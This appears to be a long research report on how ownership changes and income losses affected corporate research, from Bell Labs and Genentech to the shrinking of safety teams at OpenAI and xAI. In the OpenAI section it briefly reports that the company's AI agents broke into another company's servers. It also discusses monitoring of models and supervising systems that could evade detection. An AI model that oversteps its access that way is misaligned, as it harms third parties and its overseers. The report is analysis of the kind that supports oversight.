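For most of the twentieth century, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of America's telephone service, and Bell Labs did their research. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) explains that most of Bell's local phone companies paid a levy on their revenue to fund the laboratory, with the approval of state regulators. Callers had little choice of supplier, so this funding was secure. Bell Labs spent some of it on long-term research, which led to the transistor and information theory.

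Secure funding did not protect research at Bell Labs that threatened AT&T's sales. An engineer there developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought customers who feared being recorded would make fewer calls. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, give this as an example of a monopolist's reluctance to replace its own products.

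To settle an antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local phone companies on January 1, 1984. It kept most of Bell Labs but lost the levy they had paid, and competitors began to take its long-distance customers. AT&T's research and development budget still rose from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a magazine article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. The National Research Council reports that Bell Labs and its offshoots together had about 1,200 researchers in 1981 and 1,920 in 1997.

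Bell Labs' research became more practical after AT&T reorganized into business units in 1989. From the early 1990s, about half of the lab's researchers worked with those units on joint projects with set timetables. Scores of veterans quit. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* reports that so many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, that their old colleagues called it Bell Labs West.

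In 1996 AT&T split off its equipment business as a new company, Lucent, which took the Bell Labs name and about three-quarters of the researchers. Lucent's chairman put his headquarters inside Bell Labs. A couple of years later, the Physical Research Laboratory at Bell Labs had about 140 researchers, and nearly half of their work was aimed more than 20 years ahead.

The worst cuts came when Lucent's sales collapsed. By October 2001, Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, and about 60 of them did basic research in the physical sciences, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). The physical sciences team had numbered 300 to 400 in the late 1970s. Some of the recent losses were transfers to Agere, the components business Lucent was spinning off, which took a third of the physics group. Lucent merged with the French company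 Alcatel in 2006, and Feder (2008), in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, found only a few scientists still doing basic physics there.

Changes of owner and losses of income mostly happened at different times, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

| Date | Owner | Income | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | AT&T kept most of the laboratory | Local companies' levy ended and competition grew | Budget rose, but work gradually became more practical |
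| 1996 | Lucent took over | Sales grew | Basic physical research partly recovered |
| 2000–2001 | Lucent | Sales collapsed | Number of researchers halved |
| 2006–2008 | Merged with Alcatel | Heavy losses | Basic physics nearly disappeared |

Under its new owner, research recovered when sales were good and shrank when they fell, so loss of income explains the decline better than the change of owner does. The 1984 breakup still contributed, because it ended the monopoly that had made the income secure. Most of the damage took more than five years to appear, and the research budget showed no harm in 1988.

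Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied the breakup's effects outside the company by comparing patents in the technical fields where Bell had been active with patents in closely related fields where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's fields from 1982 to 1990 than they otherwise would have, an increase of 19 percent. Companies other than Bell accounted for the whole increase, and more than a third of it came from companies that had never patented before. The patents also covered a wider range of approaches.

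Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup by combining the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that matched Bell's earlier record. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a shortfall equal to 24 percent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. But a similar comparison for patents in the top tenth for citations showed a gain of about 16 a year, or 37 percent of Bell's earlier average for such patents. The estimate of the overall fall may be too high. IBM made up almost half of the comparison for total patents, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced Bell's breakup, which may have encouraged IBM to patent more.

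These results are good evidence that a field can gain while its leading laboratory shrinks, but weaker evidence about long-term research, because they stop in 1990, before the deepest cuts, and few patents come from the most basic science. Outside companies also gained because the breakup let them sell equipment to the local phone companies, which had previously bought almost everything from AT&T's own factories. Breaking up an AI developer would not by itself give outside safety researchers a similar opening, because they would need funding and access to its unreleased models.

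### Genentech under Roche

The Swiss drug company Roche had owned most of Genentech since 1990 but largely left it alone. In July 2008 it offered to buy the rest, and many Genentech employees feared Roche would lay them off and take their drugs. Genentech responded with a cash retention program worth about $371 million for nearly all its staff, according to BioCentury's *Genentech, Roche deal* (2008). The two companies agreed on a price of $46.8 billion in March 2009.

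Roche (2009) announced that Genentech's research and early development would remain an independent center in South San Francisco. Roche merged Genentech's late-stage trials and manufacturing into its own operations and expected much of its savings to come from that consolidation. According to Xconomy's *Genentech, Roche Find New Balance Three Years Post-Merger* (2012), Roche then had two research units, which each developed their own compounds until the end of Phase II and handed them to a single group for the final trials. CHEManager's *After Roche Merger, Biotech Tail Wags Big Pharma Dog* (2012) calls the arrangement a concession to Genentech, which feared that its top scientists would leave.

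In July 2009 Genentech's head of research said that none of its scientists had left since the deal with Roche closed in March, according to BioCentury's *Roche provides update on Genentech integration* (2009). BioCentury's *Genentech's staying power* (2009), published that spring, attributed the retention partly to the weak economy, which presumably left scientists with fewer places to go. Genentech's second-ranking research executive left for Rockefeller University in 2010. The company's own history, *Not Business as Usual*, acknowledges that many influential employees left but gives no number, so it is hard to say whether the losses were unusual for a company of Genentech's size.

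When Roche cut jobs, it mostly spared Genentech, the laboratory it had bought. In November 2010 Roche announced 4,800 job cuts worldwide. Its own research unit lost 600 positions, while Genentech's scientists were largely exempt. In June 2012 Roche decided to close its 80-year-old research site in Nutley, New Jersey, with the loss of 1,000 jobs. That left about 2,000 people in each of the two research units, Roche's own and Genentech's.

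Roche had a strong commercial reason to keep its promise. Its four best-selling drugs in 2011 all came from Genentech's laboratories and made up 55 percent of its drug sales. If Genentech's scientists had left, Roche would have lost much of what it had paid for. An AI developer's safety team can rarely threaten a comparable loss by leaving.

It is unclear how much the arrangement improved Genentech's output. Xconomy reported that each unit had about 30 new drugs in development in 2012, and one brokerage traced five of Roche's seven most promising drugs to Genentech. But drugs take so long to develop that many of these must have begun before the takeover. Genentech (2026) counts 27 new medicines launched over the last sixteen years, but Roche sells its own drugs under the Genentech name in the United States, so the count probably includes some that Genentech's scientists did not discover.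 *Productivity Assessment in Roche's R&D Following Genentech 2009 Acquisition* (Chacón Franco, 2015) found an overall improvement in six measures, but they cover the whole Roche group. There is good evidence that Genentech's research survived the takeover, but much weaker evidence that it did better than it would have otherwise.

Genentech's unit and Roche's own are still separate. Around 2018 Roche's chief executive, Severin Schwan, told analysts they would merge only "over my dead body", according to Oncology Pipeline's *Just how independent is Genentech?*, and in February 2026 Roche named a new head for its own unit (Roche, 2026). Programs inside Genentech have been less secure. In 2024 the company merged its cancer immunology department into another group, and the scientist who had set up the department left. Genentech said this was its own scientific decision, according to Fierce Biotech's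 *Genentech to shut down cancer immunology research department amid broader R&D rethink*, but Oncology Pipeline presumed that Roche was behind it. In June 2026 Fierce Biotech reported that Genentech was restructuring again and closing its infectious disease and physiological chemistry teams, including one whose head, in physiological chemistry, had worked there for 29 years.

An AI developer's promise to keep a safety division independent would likewise protect the division's projects only from outside decisions. The division's own leaders could still end its longest projects, even if the developer kept the promise for years.

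### AstraZeneca's reorganization

AstraZeneca is the best case for the view that upheaval can improve research. Its chief executive, David Brennan, left in June 2012 after shareholders grew unhappy with its failures in late-stage trials. Pascal Soriot, who had run Genentech after Roche took it over, became his permanent successor that October. In March 2013 Soriot announced that AstraZeneca would move its British research from Alderley Park, in northwest England, to a new $500 million site in Cambridge. He expected the wider reorganization to eliminate about 1,600 jobs and relocate some 2,500 more. In 2014 the company fought off a takeover bid from Pfizer.

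The share of AstraZeneca's candidate drugs expected to complete Phase III rose from 4 percent for 2005–2010 to 19 percent for 2012–2016, according to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018).

AstraZeneca began to change its research methods in 2011, before Brennan left, which is the main reason not to credit the upheaval. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's earlier projects and set out five tests for a new one. Researchers had to show that they had the right target in the body, that the drug would reach the right tissue, that it was safe, that they knew which patients it would help, and that it could sell. Soriot kept this approach, and he kept Menelas Pangalos, who had joined in 2010 to lead much of the early research. The people and rules closest to the science therefore changed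 less than one might expect from the change of chief executive and the move to Cambridge.

Soriot's decisions also had little time to cause the improvement. Candidates usually need more than five years to get through all three phases, so few of those chosen after October 2012 could have finished by the end of 2016. The lung cancer drug Tagrisso was unusually fast, going from its first patient to American approval in under three years, but AstraZeneca's chemists had discovered it at Alderley Park, the site Soriot decided to close. He could still have contributed to the improvement by funding Tagrisso generously and stopping weaker drugs early.

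A higher success rate does not necessarily mean more drugs. Testing 100 candidates with a 4 percent success rate yields four drugs, and testing 21 with a 19 percent rate also yields about four. A company that becomes much stricter about which candidates it tests can therefore raise its success rate nearly fivefold without producing more drugs, though it saves the cost of testing the other 79. Jensen would count that saving as a benefit of discipline, but the number of useful drugs matters more to patients.

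Some improvement was also likely without any reform. The 2005–2010 results were worse than the industry average, and very bad periods tend to be followed by better ones, partly because bad luck seldom lasts. Drug companies in general were recovering too. Chacón Franco reports that American regulators approved 41 new drugs in 2014, the most in 18 years. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they don't show whether its methods work for more novel biology. AstraZeneca also wrote the report on its results itself, and that report covered only one of its research units.

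Better project selection probably contributed, because the five tests addressed known causes of failure. The case shows that a research organization can improve while its parent changes leaders, moves laboratories and fights a takeover, but it is much weaker evidence that the upheaval caused the improvement. A safety program facing a new chief executive might fare similarly if its research leaders stayed and everyone had already agreed on how to recognize a failing project.

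### Twitter's algorithmic ethics team

Roche and AstraZeneca expected research to bring in future sales. Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team looked for harm from Twitter's own algorithms, so it is the closest precedent in this section for safety research that may require a company to restrain its products.

Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in auditing algorithms, took charge of the team in early 2021. It soon found that Twitter's photo-cropping software favored white people and women, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. In August the team offered prizes to outsiders who found further biases in the same software.

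Its best-known study, released in October 2021, tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave some politicians more reach than others. Since 2016, Twitter had withheld personalized ranking from a randomly chosen 1 percent of its users, who saw the newest posts first. The researchers compared how far politicians' posts spread among these users and among those with ranked timelines. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm boosted the political right more than the left. The researchers did not know why, and Chowdhury said the team would investigate this next.

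Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022. Eight days later the company laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, including almost the entire ethics team. That was too little time for anyone to judge the team's research carefully.

Money was certainly part of the reason for the layoffs. Musk had borrowed about $13 billion for the purchase and said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. But the cuts were uneven. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, said the layoffs had removed about 15 percent of his department. At least at first, Twitter kept most of the people who dealt with abusive posts and accounts day to day, but it lost nearly all of those who studied how its algorithms caused harm. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to keep the staff who monitor released models and dismiss those doing long-term research.

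Musk's stated aims did not conflict with the team's subject. He had promised to make Twitter's algorithms public, and in March 2023 the company published much of its recommendation code, but not the trained models or the data needed to reproduce their results. A month earlier, it had announced that it would end the free data access many outside researchers relied on.

Some of the team's expertise survived elsewhere. Chowdhury co-founded a nonprofit that tests AI systems and helped organize a large public test of chatbots in 2023. But only Twitter could experiment by changing how it ranked posts for a random sample of its users. Outsiders could study the posts people saw, but they could not run such experiments to investigate the ethics team's question about political reach.

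## OpenAI from the 2023 board crisis to the 2026 reorganizations

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, from July 2023 to May 2024. Unlike Twitter's ethics team, which lasted eight days under a new owner, it began and ended under the same chief executive, Sam Altman. In between, the board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. Whether that crisis ended the team's research depends largely on when OpenAI started refusing the team compute.

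Some of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was OpenAI's main early funder and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's charitable mission, and several former insiders testified under oath at a three-week trial in spring 2026. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had not sued over the Superalignment team, so the verdict doesn't settle how much compute the team received.

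### The promise of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to its Superalignment team. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The work would therefore need far more compute late in the program than at the beginning, though the team also wanted to run large experiments from the start.

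Altman had earlier talked of endowing a prize. In spring 2023 he began to argue for an in-house team instead, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. thezvi quotes its main passages on the subject in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told them the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool", which makes it sound like one of the concessions to employees that Holmstrom described.

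### The board crisis

Sutskever was on the board and helped organize Altman's removal. In an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that he had considered the removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. His doubts therefore went back to 2022, before the Superalignment team existed, so a dispute over the team's compute cannot have started them.

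In a 52-page memo to three independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified in May 2026 that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported the testimony.

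Much of the memo was secondhand. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with several of the people involved. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati later testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. The allegation was serious, but it concerned a pre-release review, not long-term research.

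Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the board worried about his resistance to oversight and could not trust what he told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Safety was part of the dispute, since these directors thought the stakes for AI safety were rising, but their testimony was mainly about honesty and control.

The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about it. But hundreds threatened to quit unless Altman returned, as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* describes. That weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded after leaving in 2020, but the talks ended almost immediately. Altman returned within days, with Sutskever voting in favor. Sutskever and several other directors who had supported the firing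 then left the board.

A law firm investigated the affair for the new board but produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so there is no independent public finding on whether safety research played any part.

The staff revolt probably weakened the Superalignment team. Hundreds of employees had just shown they would leave for Altman, which made a threat by about 25 safety researchers to leave over compute look small. If OpenAI had promised the compute to keep those researchers, it now had less need to honor the promise.

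### When OpenAI refused the compute

OpenAI reviewed each team's compute every quarter, and researchers could request more between reviews for new projects. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. They said that the company routinely refused the team's requests for extra compute, even though its total never came close to 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

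The board crisis can't be the only reason the team lacked compute. Five of the six sources said the shortage got worse after the crisis, which implies that it had already begun, and the sixth said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. All six agreed that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. The announcement also came four and a half months before the firing, long enough for at least one quarterly review.

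Leike's account supports the majority on what happened next. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that it had been getting harder to do the research. He didn't say how much compute the team had before November, and nobody has published its quarterly allocations. The evidence that conditions worsened is therefore reasonably good, but it doesn't show by how much.

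Farrow and Marantz published the first estimate of how much compute the team received. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's total. One researcher said most of it was on OpenAI's oldest machines, with its worst chips. The researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because, she said, the commitment had never been realistic.

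If that account is accurate, at least one senior executive thought the promise was unrealistic from the day OpenAI announced it. This is stronger evidence than anything in Kahn's report that the board crisis was not the original cause, and it holds regardless of when the conversation took place. However, the account relies on the recollections of people who had lost the argument.

The 1 to 2 percent can't be compared directly with the promised 20 percent because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by a certain date, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of all the compute the company had. For illustration, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute and planned to use 25 a year. The safety effort would have been promised 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. One to two percent of 25 units is 0.25 to 0.5 units,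 at most a tenth of the promised 5. If the company's total had since doubled to 50 units a year, the same share would have been 0.5 to 1 unit, at most a fifth of the promised 5.

The wording gave OpenAI some flexibility because it didn't specify how much compute the company would provide each year or how much would go to other teams. The team could in theory have received most of its share in the fourth year. But if OpenAI had intended this, it would have had little reason to tell Leike that the promise was unrealistic.

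Fortune and the New Yorker may have interviewed some of the same people, so their sources can't be counted as ten separate people. Most were anonymous. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, so they were less likely to be talking casually, though some may also have been angry with the company.

thezvi's own verdict is that Superalignment "was always fake". This goes too far, because the team had a full staff and in December 2023 published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Such results are possible on a small budget. In Gan's model of how compute affects safety research, a program with a tenth of its normal compute still learns at about two-thirds of its normal pace. The model is probably too optimistic here, since one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

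### The closures of 2024 to 2026

After Altman's return, Sutskever remained an employee for six months but never came back to work. Some reports said he was still leading Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it. They also said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. The crisis damaged the research most clearly by removing the executive who could defend the team's budget, though the team kept its name and most of its people.

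Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told their team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. At least six other safety researchers had left various OpenAI teams in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", which sounds more like a long decline than a reaction to one event.

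Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving, testifying that he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company. He had little incentive to criticize OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in it and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. So his testimony is weak evidence that the crisis or the lack of compute didn't matter.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of it. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified that OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs inside the company. She found none that let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. The Mendocino Voice also reports that she heard at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close. Kahn's date of May 2024 is more likely to be right, because Kahn reported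 the closure when it happened.

Campbell said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products over her years there. Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company in 2023, the same year as the Superalignment promise, so the commercial pressure she described had begun to build before the board crisis. She also worried that the directors who joined after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced. Although Musk's lawyers called her as a witness and she had lost her team, her description of a gradual shift matches Kokotajlo's.

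Altman had announced another group, Mission Alignment, on September 25, 2024, a month before AGI Readiness closed. OpenAI shut Mission Alignment in February 2026. Joshua Achiam, the researcher most associated with the group, had moved from making AI safer to imagining its future, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), and had left OpenAI by July 2026. OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit company in October 2025, while the group still existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

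### The 2026 merger and the Preparedness dispute

OpenAI merged safety into research in July 2026. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that all safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety, had held that job since 2024. His responsibilities ranged from aligning models to testing them for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Stan points out that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

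The dispute over the Preparedness team began a month later, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. According to the newspaper, separate people were responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) repeated the report and added that nobody seemed to have lost a job.

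OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. Constantin added this response to the article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but they dispute whether those people still form a team. The new arrangement gives each subject a clear owner, which Holmstrom and Milgrom would approve of, but a danger that spans subjects could get less attention. For example, a model that improves itself might also become better at breaking into computers, and only Jain would be responsible for both.

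OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it goes public, according to the Financial Times. A company in that position has reason to show investors a simpler organization, so this is some evidence for Stein's theory of investor pressure. But Preparedness mostly tested existing models, so even if OpenAI did disband it, that wouldn't show a cut in long-horizon research.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

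OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain exactly what the three had done.

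The researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership and safety oversight groups. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. According to ABC News, Korbak said he had heard that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in that summer after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

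Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing what OpenAI's investigation found and how the company had treated similar breaches by other staff.

The damage to research depends only partly on who was right. Balesni's project was close to long-horizon research because it concerned whether people will still be able to monitor future models, and it relied on trust between companies. The three also feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. If they were right, researchers still at OpenAI may avoid questions that require sharing evidence with outsiders, an effect that would not appear in counts of departures.

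David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned that autumn. He worked on explaining the risks of OpenAI's current models to the public, so his departure hurts disclosure more than long-term research.

### OpenAI's case for integration

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism in May 2024. They argued that safety work should be closely tied to the models under development, with rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They believed evidence from real systems was a better guide to future risks than theory alone. Their argument has some merit, because a separate team can spend years on problems that the next generation of models won't have.

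Altman also defended the company's commercial side in court, testifying that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Safety researchers could indeed get more computing power from a small share of a very large budget than from a large share of a small one. But that helps only if OpenAI gives the chips to long-term research, and the Superalignment team's experience suggests it may not.

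OpenAI's best evidence for integration came in August 2026, when it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did this after the July break-in and after tests of an unreleased model, Astra, left it unable to rule out a critical cybersecurity risk. A new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covered, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) gives these details.

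OpenAI delayed a leading model a few weeks after merging safety into research, even though such a delay is expensive. This suggests that safety still had some influence after the merger. It also shows that the company can find a lot of compute for safety when it sees an immediate need.

The 20 percent applies only to the work that the system monitors, so it is not the share that OpenAI promised in 2023. If that work used a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would add 5 percent to the total.

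Monitoring also has a different purpose from the research planned for the Superalignment team. Developers use it to detect recognizable problems in today's models with today's methods, while the Superalignment plan was about models whose behavior people can't judge well enough to recognize what is wrong. More monitoring makes current work safer, but by itself it does not produce a method for supervising a system that has learned to avoid detection.

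Monitoring can help long-term safety research by catching real misbehavior for researchers to study, and that research may lead to better monitors. The two can also compete for chips. OpenAI hasn't said whether the extra monitoring left more or less compute for long-term research.

### Where the research went

Leike, one of the Superalignment program's leaders, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue work on one of the program's main questions, how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The move gave him access to Anthropic's unreleased models in place of OpenAI's.

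Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. He testified that its purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research" and declined to say much more. The company had raised more than $3 billion by late 2025, according to CTech, so his departure may well have increased the funding for his ideas. It is unclear how much other safety researchers gain from this, because the company is secretive and, by his own description, its research does not continue the old program.

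The researchers who stayed at OpenAI are harder to track. Balesni's project on monitoring future models was active until 2026, so the company continued some forward-looking work.

Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". According to Tech Brew, when Farrow and Marantz asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". The reply is weak evidence about what researchers do each day, but it would have been surprising in 2023, when OpenAI advertised this work as one of its central commitments.

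The AGI Readiness team's work on concentrated power seems to have suffered more. Campbell could not find a position at OpenAI where she could pursue it, and the subject has no obvious place in a team that trains or tests models. Integration helps research useful to model builders, so questions about what companies themselves might do with powerful AI are among the most likely to be dropped.

### How much the board crisis explains

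Setting changes in leadership beside changes in safety research makes it easier to judge whether one led to the other.

| Date | Leadership and legal form | Safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to November 2023 | Altman leads OpenAI | Superalignment receives far less compute than promised |
| November 2023 | Board fires and reinstates Altman | Sutskever stops directing the team, and most sources say compute gets scarcer |
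| May 2024 | Sutskever leaves OpenAI | Leike resigns and OpenAI closes Superalignment |
| October 2024 | Altman remains in charge | AGI Readiness closes |
| October 2025 | For-profit conversion completed | Mission Alignment continues |
| February 2026 | Altman remains in charge | Mission Alignment closes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI prepares to sell shares | Safety teams merge with research |

The team was short of compute before the board crisis and was closed after it, so the crisis probably sped up the decline of a program that was already in trouble. Shleifer and Summers's theory, in which new leaders break their predecessors' promises, explains only part of this, because the chief executive and the officials who allocated compute were the same before and after the crisis. Still, the promise depended on Sutskever, and it became easier to ignore once he had lost his influence.

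OpenAI's growing commercial ambitions are also a plausible common cause, since they could have reduced the team's compute and, separately, deepened the directors' mistrust of Altman. In that case, the research might have declined even if the board had not tried to fire him. Sutskever's long-standing doubts and Campbell's description of a gradual shift toward products both fit this explanation, though neither proves it.

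Comparing OpenAI with a calmer developer would help isolate the crisis's effect, but Anthropic published no figures for safety compute in 2023 or 2024. Its research output would be a poor substitute because Anthropic gained Leike when he left OpenAI. The later closures of OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams offer a rough internal comparison. There was no further attempt to remove the chief executive before either closure, which suggests that OpenAI was inclined to close separate safety teams even in quieter times. But the crisis had already reshaped the board and strengthened the chief executive's position, so these closures can't show what would have happened if the directors had never fired him.

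The closures also differ in how much research they ended. Superalignment lost both its leaders and any prospect of the compute it had been promised, so its closure cut the program even though some of the work continued elsewhere. The evidence on the July 2026 merger so far consists mostly of new job titles and reporting lines, which aren't enough to determine whether any long project lost staff or chips.

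## xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic compared

OpenAI's board crisis came during a broader turn toward products, so we can't tell from OpenAI alone whether turmoil cuts safety research. Four other developers help to separate the effects of turmoil from those of commercial pressure. SpaceX bought xAI, Meta kept reorganizing its AI division, and Google merged its two main AI laboratories, while Anthropic kept the same leaders throughout. If turmoil were the main cause of cuts, safety research should have shrunk at xAI, Meta and Google and held steady at Anthropic. The clearest exception is Google, where safety research did not shrink.

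### xAI before and after the SpaceX deal

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. On February 2, 2026, his rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it was acquiring xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk already ran both companies, so the deal gave xAI a new parent company without changing who led it.

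His remaining co-founders left quickly after that. Four of the eleven had already gone by the end of January, and *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) dates the first exit to mid-2024. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that nine had gone by mid-March, and The Next Web (2026) counted all eleven as gone by March 28. Seven founders therefore left within eight weeks of the deal, compared with four before it. More than 50 researchers and engineers also left after the acquisition, according to The Information, some by choice and others because they were dismissed.

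The deal probably sped up these departures, but not necessarily because people objected to it. Field (2026) points out in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that employees who owned xAI stock now had more money to start their own companies, and several did. Bernstein suspected a similar motive among inventors whose companies had gone public. Musk said that some people had to go as part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

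Two former employees told Field that xAI had stopped doing safety work. One said the company had let its safety team go and that safety was "a dead org". The other said there was no safety work on either the image model or the chatbot, Grok, and that engineers released changes immediately and for a long time did so without any human review. Both spoke anonymously and had left before the restructuring that followed the deal. But the organization chart Musk published afterwards supports their accounts, because it divided xAI into four areas and did not mention a safety team.

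Musk replied that safety is everyone's job at xAI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) summarizes his view as being that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders. OpenAI's Superalignment team offers some support for the claim about power, since it was publicly promised compute that it could not get. But sharing responsibility among everyone has a practical drawback. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, were worried about the images Grok was producing but had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

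The same investigation is the best evidence on whether the safety team shrank before the merger. For most of 2025 the team had only two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In early December 2025, two months before the SpaceX deal, three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had earlier released its Grok 4 model, in July 2025, without a published safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results.

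Ba, the co-founder in charge of research and safety, left about a week after the deal, so the acquisition may have ended the little safety research xAI still had, but it can't explain why there was so little beforehand.

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, blames Ba. Kim claims in a lawsuit that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim that Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions. Field's sources blame Musk, and one said that Musk regards safety as a form of censorship.

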